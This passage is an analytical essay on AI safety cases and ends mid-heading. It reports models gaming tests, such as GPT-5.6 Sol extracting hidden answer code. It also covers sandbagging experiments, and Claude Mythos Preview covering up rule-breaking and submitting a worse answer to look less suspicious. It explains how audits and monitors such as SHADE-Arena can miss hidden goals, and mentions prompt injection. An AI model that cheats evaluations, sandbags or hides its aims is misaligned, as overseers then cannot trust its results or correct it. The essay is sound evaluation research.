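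In 2026 Anthropic looked for this unspoken awareness in its models' internal activity. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the company found signs of it on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in 16% of a destructive-coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. By comparison, about 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts in one alignment evaluation contained open mentions of a possible test. Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview considered the possibility without saying so in about 29% of its behavioural tests.

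The gap between 26% and under 1% is large, but the comparison is partly between coding problems and ordinary chat. To find out how much of the gap comes from the test itself, Anthropic would need to take the same measurement on customers' real coding work. The 16% figure matters most for the coding-agent company because it comes from a test that covers the kind of harm in the company's claim.

None of these figures shows that awareness changes behaviour, but OpenAI and Apollo Research tested that more directly, in work that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe. After they trained models not to scheme, the models acted covertly less often but were also more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning. Awareness therefore affected the result, and part of the apparent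 improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising the test.

Training away situational awareness would make AI products less useful. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that developers are working to increase it for this reason. Customers want the coding agent, for example, to know whether it is working on a live database or on a copy that it can safely delete.

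### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at software work. METR expresses this as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

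METR counts it as cheating when a model gets a better result by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its estimate for the model therefore depended on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

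| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

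Counting a cheating run as a failure is fair if METR wants to know how often the model does the job it was given. But it is poor evidence that the model could not have done the job honestly, because nobody saw it try. A developer making an inability argument would therefore be wrong to rely on the 11.3-hour figure, even though it comes from the standard method. Counting cheats as successes can overstate the model's ability, since finding a hole in a test is a different skill from doing several weeks of engineering. That skill is still worrying if the safety case depends on a sandbox or a permission filter.

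All three estimates also depend on METR catching the cheating, since the model would get full credit under every rule for an undetected cheat. METR adds that the wording of a task and the instructions around it can change how often a model cheats.

METR instead judged the model's danger from OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, and METR concluded that it would not enable fully automated AI research. The trend is a reasonable guide when a test breaks down, but it would be least reliable for a model that departed from it. A confidentiality agreement also required OpenAI to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on private information.

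METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring. OpenAI had noticed the cheating and some attempts to conceal misbehaviour, and had told METR about them, which suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. By this reasoning, a future model with a much cleaner record could be more alarming, because it might have learned to avoid detection. But the developer might instead have fixed the problem. To tell which, an assessor has to know how often the developer would catch a model that was hiding something.

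### Planting flaws to test the testers

Laboratory scientists check a test with a positive control, a sample known to contain what the test should detect. If the test misses it, a negative result on other samples means little. AI researchers similarly use auditing games to estimate how well their methods detect flaws. One team plants a flaw in a model, and another team looks for it without knowing what it is.

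Taylor and colleagues ran a red-team/blue-team game on sandbagging at the UK AI Security Institute. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on at least one test unless a particular trigger was present. Each of the two had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the trigger, which showed that it had the ability. The other three models were benign, but two had distracting habits such as switching languages. The blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers.

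The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models and one of the two sandbaggers, and declared the other sandbagger the only model fit to deploy. It then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. It caught the sandbagger it had missed and stopped suspecting one benign model, but lost confidence in its correct verdict on the sandbagger it had suspected at first.

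Somebody tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the first result doesn't show that the blue team was worse than chance. The red team had also set out to fool it. In an earlier practice round with simpler models, the blue team's ordinary methods mostly worked, though it still missed one sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and a single blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

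Removing sandbagging was more successful than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the test brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters for an inability argument, because the developer needs to know what the model can do and can use the higher score without knowing why the first one was low.

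The method worked only when the researchers trained the model on the kind of task it was sandbagging, and it requires somebody who can supply a correct answer. Performance may also be harder to restore in models that developed sandbagging on their own than in models that a red team trained to respond to a trigger.

In a larger experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an AI agent finds hidden behaviour. It used 56 versions of an open model, each trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was correct.

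Using only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%, while a tool meant to make the models more honest lowered it to 22.3%. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but improved much less on models that had learned it from examples. A safety case that cites a detection rate should therefore state what kind of flaw the rate applies to.

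The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model might do better. All 56 versions had a planted behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one. This matters because the blue team in the sandbagging game at first suspected every benign model.

### Anthropic's record with hidden goals

Anthropic has tried its own audits on models that it deliberately misaligned, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, summarises the results:

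- Human investigators identified the problem in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to be subtly misaligned and hard to catch.
- An automated audit found odd behaviour in 7 of 10 versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 that had instructions to behave oddly. One of the three misses was passive sandbagging on research, which is easy to confuse with ordinary weakness.
- The same kind of audit rated four misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as less well aligned than their ordinary counterparts. A brief manual review then found highly concerning deception in all four, and milder problems in the four ordinary versions too.
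- A person working with an automated auditor identified three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had trained to undermine the company, and did not accuse two benign ones. Anthropic had not trained the three to hide what they were doing.

In the most recent exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only in circumstances that the audit did not recreate, and the audit missed the flaw. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use detected the harmful behaviour, and its data-checking tools detected the training data that caused it. The company could not have relied on the audit alone to find this flaw.

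Anthropic designed only two of these flaws to be hard to find, those in the first and most recent exercises, and its auditors found one of them. At 95% confidence, one success in two attempts is compatible with a probability of detecting such a flaw anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The other exercises are better evidence that the audit catches a model that makes little effort to hide.

### The Mythos Preview assessment

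In April 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Mythos Preview would act on its own in ways that made a later catastrophe more likely, such as sabotaging safety research or escaping the company's control. It judged the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals in its tests, by which it means harmful aims that the model pursues consistently across situations. It did find that the model sometimes broke rules to finish difficult tasks, and that early versions in rare cases tried to cover this up. Either the model had no other dangerous tendencies, or it had others and hid them, or it had others that the tests never triggered. Anthropic considered the first possibility by far the most likely.

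The main reason for discounting hiding was that Mythos Preview seemed bad at it. One test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model a secret side task and checks whether it can finish without a monitor noticing. When Mythos Preview wrote out long reasoning, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. This argument depends on the model being unable to hide, and sandbagging could undermine it, because a model with something to hide would benefit from doing badly on the test.

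Anthropic accepts that it cannot rule out sandbagging, and it expects that Mythos Preview can probably tell that these are tests. Taylor and colleagues had found that training a model on the tasks was the most reliable way to remove sandbagging. Anthropic did not do this, reasoning that the obvious version of the training would teach the model to beat the monitor and so make it look better at hiding than it is. Mythos Preview also did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret and at performing an action at a chosen low rate, which looked odd because Mythos Preview is more capable in general.

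Anthropic reasonably replies that scores on the side-task tests rose at a plausible pace from one generation of models to the next. To fake that, Mythos Preview would have had to work out roughly what score people expected and hit it, without revealing the plan in its written reasoning. But in one transcript from a separate sandbagging test, it had several unfairly good answers and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. A technical error had also exposed the model's written reasoning to the scoring programs in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. That could have taught the model to write more acceptable reasoning, and Anthropic doesn't know whether it did.

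Anthropic responded to evaluation awareness in two main ways. Its researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse, but not much more deceptive or power-seeking. Anthropic has no direct evidence that this method would reliably expose a hidden tendency. It relied more on records of its staff using the model for real work, which it calls inherently immune to evaluation awareness. Those records avoid the problem of artificial tests, but they are weaker evidence about a model that behaves well in ordinary work and waits for a rare, valuable opportunity. They also cover only the tools that staff had used so far, so a new tool could trigger behaviour that nobody had seen.

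### How much rests on the prior

The tests alone don't justify calling the risk "very low". Anthropic also started from what it calls a "moderately strong prior belief" that its training would not produce coherent misaligned goals. If the audit would catch half of all models with such goals, a clean result lowers an initial 1% probability of such goals to 0.5%, and an initial 20% probability to 11%. The argument for a low initial probability therefore matters more than the audit.

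Anthropic argues that evidence from other models supports a low prior probability that Mythos Preview has a hidden, misaligned goal. Earlier models were too poor at concealment to hide a consistent bad aim through months of heavy use, and nobody saw signs of one. Mythos Preview came from a similar process. Anthropic also searched its training exercises for ones that would reward seeking power and found none that worried it. When it deliberately tried to produce misaligned models, small changes to its normal training did not readily make them coherently or subtly misaligned. On this view, anyone who suspects a hidden goal has to explain where it came from and why it has left no trace in so much real work.

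The weakest step is the inference from the old models to the new one. Anthropic acknowledges that the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases, so it gives the earlier models' record less weight. The deliberate attempts to produce misalignment used Claude Sonnet 4, a much less capable model. A short record of successes also can't support a very low risk estimate on its own, as Littlewood and Strigini showed for software. The rest of the support has to come from an understanding of how training produces goals, which is still limited.

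A low prior is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of a safety case, whose reader is supposed to start by assuming that the system is unsafe. Anthropic can still use what it knows about earlier models, but it has to present that knowledge as part of the argument, where reviewers can challenge it. The *Alignment Risk Update* does this, and also explains why the company's confidence had fallen.

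A reviewer who doesn't share the prior could ask for a better audit. If they think there is a 5% chance that the model has hidden goals and want to lower that to 0.5%, they need an audit that catches about 90% of models with hidden goals. To show with 95% confidence that its audit catches that many, Anthropic would have to plant 29 well-hidden flaws in models about as capable as the one under review and find every one.

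## Why authors and reviewers miss the errors

The engineers who write the coding agent's safety case are probably the people who built the agent. They have watched it finish thousands of tasks without trouble, and they want to release it. When they gather evidence, they will naturally start with the tests it passed. They can be honest and still never think of the insecure login page, the long sessions or the clean-up script.

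### Leveson's objection

The best-known attack on safety cases is Nancy Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, thinks that the method encourages this kind of oversight. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who set out to support a conclusion look for evidence in its favour and interpret unclear evidence as favourable. Psychologists call this confirmation bias.
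2. The author of a safety case sets out to support the conclusion that a system is safe.
3. The author will therefore tend to overlook evidence of danger.
4. A regulator who reads the case follows the author's line of thought and tends to overlook the same evidence.
5. Safety analysts should therefore try to show that the system is unsafe. Its designers have already been trying to make it safe, so another argument on their side adds little.

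The first three steps have wide support. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some other criticisms of safety cases but consider this one credible.

Engineers on a safety mailing list disputed the fourth step. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation. A contributor to another thread on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), knew companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment to aviation certifiers and to safety-case assessors, and saw no systematic bias in how the assessors worked. These are experienced people's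 impressions, not measurements. If they are right, safety cases may not add bias, but both groups of assessors could still share a bias that neither has noticed.

Buhl and colleagues require the reader to start by assuming the system is unsafe. This partly addresses Leveson's fourth step, but it does not address the third, because the author's job is still to persuade that reader.

### The Nimrod safety case

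On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The British government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to find out why. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a very hot air duct. The duct and the refuelling system had been on the aircraft for decades.

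The aircraft also had a recent safety case, which declared it acceptably safe to operate. BAE Systems had written the case for a Ministry of Defence team, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave thought competent work on the case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the accident. In passages quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), he called the safety case "riddled with errors" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool", and said it missed the key dangers.

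According to the review, BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ supported the result without properly reading the reports. Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The author, the customer and the adviser were supposed to check one another, but these checks failed because all three shared that assumption. The coding agent's model and its permission filter can fail together in the same way if they share a blind spot.

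MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe. It adds that Haddon-Cave's accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss. Haddon-Cave criticised how the armed forces used safety cases, but recommended keeping them in a shorter form, renamed "risk cases".

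### Misuse or a fault in the method

Tim Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York who developed a widely used notation for safety arguments, had described many of these failings a year earlier. His 2008 article *Are 'Safety Cases' Working?* lists seven:

- The apologetic safety case: the authors explain away a known defect because a redesign would cost too much.
- The document-centred view: the authors aim to produce a document, not a safer system.
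- The approximation to the truth: the authors claim that every hazard is under control and refer the reader to a log in which the picture is less tidy.
- The prescriptive safety case: routine detail fills the pages without adding up to an argument.
- Shelf-ware: nobody opens the document again after approval.
- An imbalance of skills: the company has people who can write a safety case but nobody who can challenge one.
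- The illusion of pictures: elaborate diagrams make authors and readers overconfident.

Kelly regarded these as misuses of safety cases, not as flaws in the idea. This defence is hard to refute, because anyone can describe a failed safety case afterwards as a misuse. But if companies under commercial pressure regularly misuse a method, a regulator has to judge it by the documents those companies will actually write. In practice, Kelly and Leveson are not so far apart, since both want somebody whose job is to attack the argument.

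### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The evaluator METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concern sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that a model could automate scientific research, including AI research.

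| Review | Private material METR received | METR's view of the conclusion | Steps METR found weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, an internal review, written answers, one staff interview | Agreed that the risk is very low | That the model can't hide its reasoning; that evaluation awareness had little effect on the alignment tests |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk is "very low but not negligible" | That the alignment tests would catch a misaligned model; that the model's abilities are limited |
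| May 2026: automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Survey questions, some monitoring results, an internal review | Agreed that the risk is very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report | That a staff survey can rule out dangerous ability; that only full automation is dangerous |

For the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent, since such pressure would make the reasoning less useful for catching bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had no special knowledge of the training, but it asked about something Anthropic had not investigated thoroughly enough.

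METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It managed only one interview before publishing and found no substantial inconsistency. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

In March 2026 Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR's two main objections remained in its updated review, probably because Anthropic could not answer them by rewording the report. For example, to show that the alignment tests were sensitive enough, Anthropic would have had to study how often the model recognised that it was being tested and how that changed its behaviour.

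METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in all three reviews, but in 2026 it relied partly on what had happened since the release. In March it said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May it said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had considered only the evidence in the report. The evidence from after the release did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so it could not have justified that decision.

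The agreement in all three reviews could also reflect which reviews were published. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. It didn't use that right, and it had let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if one hadn't appeared. METR wants to limit this right to redactions in future.

METR worked through Anthropic's claims one by one, which could draw a reviewer into the author's way of thinking, as Leveson fears. It still found gaps that were not on Anthropic's list. For instance, the sabotage report should have stated its assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. The report on automated research did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research while people still chose its direction.

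### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's evidence about automated research shows how confirmation bias can enter a safety case unintentionally. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Its main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

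Of the 16 participants, three answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

The five may well have misunderstood the question, but Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers suggested danger. If two of the other eleven had misunderstood it in a way that made their answers too reassuring, nobody would have found out. Correcting only the errors that suggest danger shifts the result towards safety, even if every correction is right.

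METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one of the five respondents as saying the model was below the threshold, although that person had never directly said so. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the public version.

The survey's wording was slanted the same way. Its title included the safety level in question, and employees read in the opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to rule that level in or out. The questions in the key table were about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR rated the wording and the follow-up as minor issues, and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

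METR was more concerned about the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, they could all have chosen it, and Anthropic would have had unanimous support for a "very low" risk. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage. Its own experiments with software developers also made it doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

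If METR is right about the risk, Anthropic's claim was true but its argument didn't support it, as with the lucky coding-agent company.

### When the developer is also the judge

An AI developer usually writes its own safety case, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is good enough. Even an honest developer may then accept more risk than the public would, because it pays for every delay but suffers only part of the harm from an accident.

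Suppose a hidden flaw in the coding agent would do 100 times as much harm as a delay. Customers would suffer four-fifths of that harm, while the company would suffer all the harm from a delay. For the company, the flaw is then only 20 times as bad as the delay, so it would accept a 4.8% chance of a flaw, even though the limit would be about 1% if it counted the harm to everyone. Liability or insurance could narrow this gap by making the company pay for more of the harm.

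Some developers have partly separated writing from reviewing. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had four authors and was published with two reviews, one by two other people at Anthropic and one by METR. Internal reviewers can see everything, but they work for the same company and may share its assumptions. Outside reviewers are more independent but see less, and Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that uses private information.

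### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access.

Six METR staff now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

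Having outside evaluators work inside the company should help most with omitted evidence. METR learned about the employee who never answered the survey question only because Anthropic told it in correspondence. A reviewer who can read the original responses could notice such a gap without knowing to ask about it. Evaluators in the building could also object to a survey's wording before anyone fills it in. But after months of working alongside a company's staff, they may start to adopt the staff's assumptions.

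Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its evaluation and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

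OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Employees' worries are often the first sign that something is wrong, so this rule could keep an early warning private until somebody can document it.

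At both companies, the developer still chooses its evaluators and decides whether to release the model, so embedded evaluators can make a bad decision more embarrassing but can't prevent it.

### Counter-cases, audit levels and publication

The most direct answer to Leveson's criticism is a counter-case, in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe. The coding-agent company could give three engineers a month to find ways to make the agent lose data, with a bonus for each one. They would be much more likely to test the agent on an eight-hour database migration than colleagues who need a clean record. If they found nothing, the company would still need to know how likely they were to find a problem if one existed.

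A counter-case doesn't help if the decision-maker doesn't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that AI tools can now generate coherent safety documents that no human understands. Their method pairs the positive account of the argument with a "negative account" that covers the doubts about it. The decision-maker also states in writing that they understand the case well enough to decide, and must support this by showing that they can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and judge whether it matters.

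The statement has a place for the decision-maker to record unease they can't yet justify, because it may point to a defeater. OpenAI's testers felt this kind of unease about the sycophantic GPT-4o, and the company overrode it because the measurements looked good.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They started from Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming, and the exercise led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone, so nobody knows whether an executive could pass by rehearsing the answers.

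Audits can range from reading the company's own documents to searching its systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know which kind of audit they are looking at. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company gives them, while those at the highest could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the first level the peak of current practice, recommended the second as a near-term goal for leading developers, and thought the top two were not yet feasible. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor.

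When safety documents are published, anyone can compare them and find some errors that auditors might miss. Anthropic had already published the first answers to its staff survey in the model's system card, so any reader could see that "none of the participants" was true only after the follow-up. But the missing answer was disclosed only in private correspondence, so publication can't replace access to unpublished information.

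### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

There is very little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues point out that nobody has established the effectiveness or value for money of most safety activities either. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) noted that little was still known even about how safety experts saw the benefits and difficulties of safety cases.

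Whether safety cases prevent accidents is hard to study. Serious accidents are rare, and an industry that adopts safety cases after a disaster usually changes its rules, equipment and training at the same time, so any of these changes could explain a later fall in accidents. The Nimrod accident shows that a bad safety case can fail to prevent an accident. Haddon-Cave believed that a good one would have prevented it, but that is a judgement about something that never happened.

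The evidence on reviews is slightly better, because people can count the errors that reviewers find. METR's draft review of the 2025 report listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had addressed many of them. These changes improved the report but did not necessarily make the model safer. Greenwell and colleagues' two trained readers mostly marked different faults in the same safety case, so a single review may miss many errors.

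A company can use such disagreement to estimate how many faults remain. If two reviewers work independently and find a and b faults, with c in common, then:

total number of faults ≈ ab / c

If one reviewer of the coding-agent case finds 10 faults, another finds 8, and 4 of these are the same, the case probably contains about 20. Together they have found 14, so about 6 remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because both reviewers will tend to find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones.

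Researchers could test Leveson's advice in a similar way by planting 20 errors in a safety case, then asking half the reviewers whether the argument supports its claim and the other half to show that the system is unsafe. If the second half found no more of the planted errors than the first, there would be much less reason to commission counter-cases.

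## Which AI failures need categories of their own

A reviewer trying to show that the coding agent is unsafe needs a list of failures to look for. Logicians, statisticians and experimental scientists wrote most of that list before AI agents were on the market, and AI researchers have since named several failures that might belong on it. A failure deserves its own category if no existing category covers it and it calls for a different remedy.

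The first condition is easy to abuse by using a very broad category. Almost any problem with a test is an undercutting defeater, because it breaks the inference from the evidence to the claim, but that category is too broad to help reviewers find problems. An older category should therefore count as covering a failure only if a reviewer who asked the usual questions for that category would discover it. The second condition excludes distinctions that make no practical difference. If one agent loses files with Greek names and another loses files with Thai names, they have different bugs, but in both cases the company needs to test more alphabets.

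### Five candidates

| Candidate | Nearest older category | What that leaves unexplained | Remedy | New category? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | External validity | Nothing, though open-ended use makes the conditions harder to list | Test the missing conditions, reweight the results or limit the use | No |
| Inputs chosen by attackers | Design basis threats, from security engineering | How ordinary text can work as an attack | Limit what the agent can do by means outside the model | No, but safety reviewers have to borrow the old one |
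| Systems that change after assessment | Configuration management, or keeping track of what the system consists of | Which changes matter when every task changes the system | State which changes the safety case covers, and renew it after any other | No |
| Evaluation gaming | Reactivity | Why repairing the faults that a test finds can make the test less reliable | Keep some tests out of training, and gather evidence that doesn't depend on the model failing to notice the test | Yes, as a special case of reactivity |
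| Evidence from the assessed model or its relatives | Common-cause failure | How a model might shape the evidence in order to pass | Get evidence from an independent source, and plant faults to check it | No, except where it is a form of evaluation gaming |

Distribution shift is a common reason for a result to lack external validity, so a reviewer will find it by asking whether the result holds for other users, tasks and conditions. The doctors who tested Epic's sepsis model at a new hospital called their study an external validation. The question is harder to answer for AI. Buhl and colleagues expect that a safety case for a leading model will often have to cover a widespread release, in which many people use the model in open-ended ways. Nuclear engineers also face more possible conditions than they can list, so they choose "design basis events", the worst credible challenges to a plant,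 such as the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this as a systematic way to handle the variety, but warn that it may be hard to list enough events to cover the uses of AI. For the coding agent, a design basis event might be an eight-hour migration of the largest database any customer has, without a backup.

A new category seems easier to justify for inputs chosen by attackers, because the four kinds of validity come from social science, where usually nobody is trying to break the experiment. Safety engineers have not always covered attacks either. Austin Long, a doctoral student who works among safety engineers at the University of York, writes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026) that they usually focus on harm from a system's intended use. Feakins and colleagues write that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains.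 But security engineers already have "design basis threats", which specify the attackers that a system must withstand.

Language models create a new vulnerability. *Agentic AI governance*, in *Solicitors Journal*, explains that an agent that reads email and websites takes in text from people its owner doesn't control, and some of that text may lead it to do something harmful. Testing its defences once isn't enough, because the risk changes with every new source the agent reads. A written instruction doesn't technically prevent the model from doing something either, since the model may misinterpret it. But an old remedy still applies, the "guard" that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, which is a simpler and better-tested component that checks what the main one does. The coding agent's permission filter is a guard, and it could block a forbidden command whatever text led to it.

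Systems that change after assessment are also a familiar problem. Bloomfield and Rushby count configuration management among the minimum requirements for trusting any system, because without it nobody knows which system the evidence is about. Agents make this harder because their behaviour depends on their memory, tools and permissions, so the risk can change while the model stays the same, as Solicitors Journal points out. If the coding agent writes a note to its memory after each task, the company would have to renew its safety case a million times a month to cover every change.

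The coding-agent company could instead state in advance how much change its safety case allows. For example, it could allow new notes but not new tools. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, the developer includes a margin for a year of expected improvements in prompts and surrounding software, and for further training above 10% of the original compute. Once the model exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

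The older methods can find these problems. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI applied three methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a generic AI developer pieced together from public documents. They found that when the developer swaps in a new model, the monitoring program keeps applying rules written for the old one until somebody updates them. They also found that one role can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but no named role can withdraw that approval.

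The same analysis applies to evidence produced by the assessed model. An agent hands over its code with an account of what it did and why, and reviewers tend to accept that account. Over months, tests and documentation written by the agent pile up, and reviewers start to use them to judge what is normal, so the agent's blind spots become part of the tests that should catch them. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about independently developed backups, which probably make a system safer but add much less to confidence, because nobody can assume that they fail independently. The coding-agent company could ask reviewers to read the code before the agent's explanation, and have people write some of the tests.

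An independent source of evidence is enough if the agent only has blind spots. If the agent misreports its work because someone will judge it, the problem is evaluation gaming.

### The argument about evaluation gaming

The argument for a separate category has three premises:

1. People who use the older methods assume that the thing they test does not act on the fact of the test.
2. Some AI systems do act on it.
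3. Larger samples and better sampling do not correct the resulting error.

The first premise is not true of all older methods. Doctors give some patients a placebo so that nobody can tell who is getting the treatment. Psychologists have long studied reactivity, the tendency of people to behave differently when they know they are being studied. *Unobtrusive Measures* (1966), by Eugene Webb, Donald Campbell and colleagues, describes many ways to avoid it, such as judging the popularity of museum exhibits by the wear on the floor in front of them.

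The premise holds for the methods that supply the numbers in a safety case. The rule of three and Littlewood and Strigini's calculation from failure-free hours both assume that the system fails as often in use as under test. That assumption was reasonable for a valve or an autopilot. Greenwell and colleagues' taxonomy of fallacies left out deliberate deception, even by the people who write the safety case. Solicitors Journal finds the same assumption in corporate AI governance, where the people in charge assume that the system will not manipulate its own review.

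### Cars that detected emissions tests

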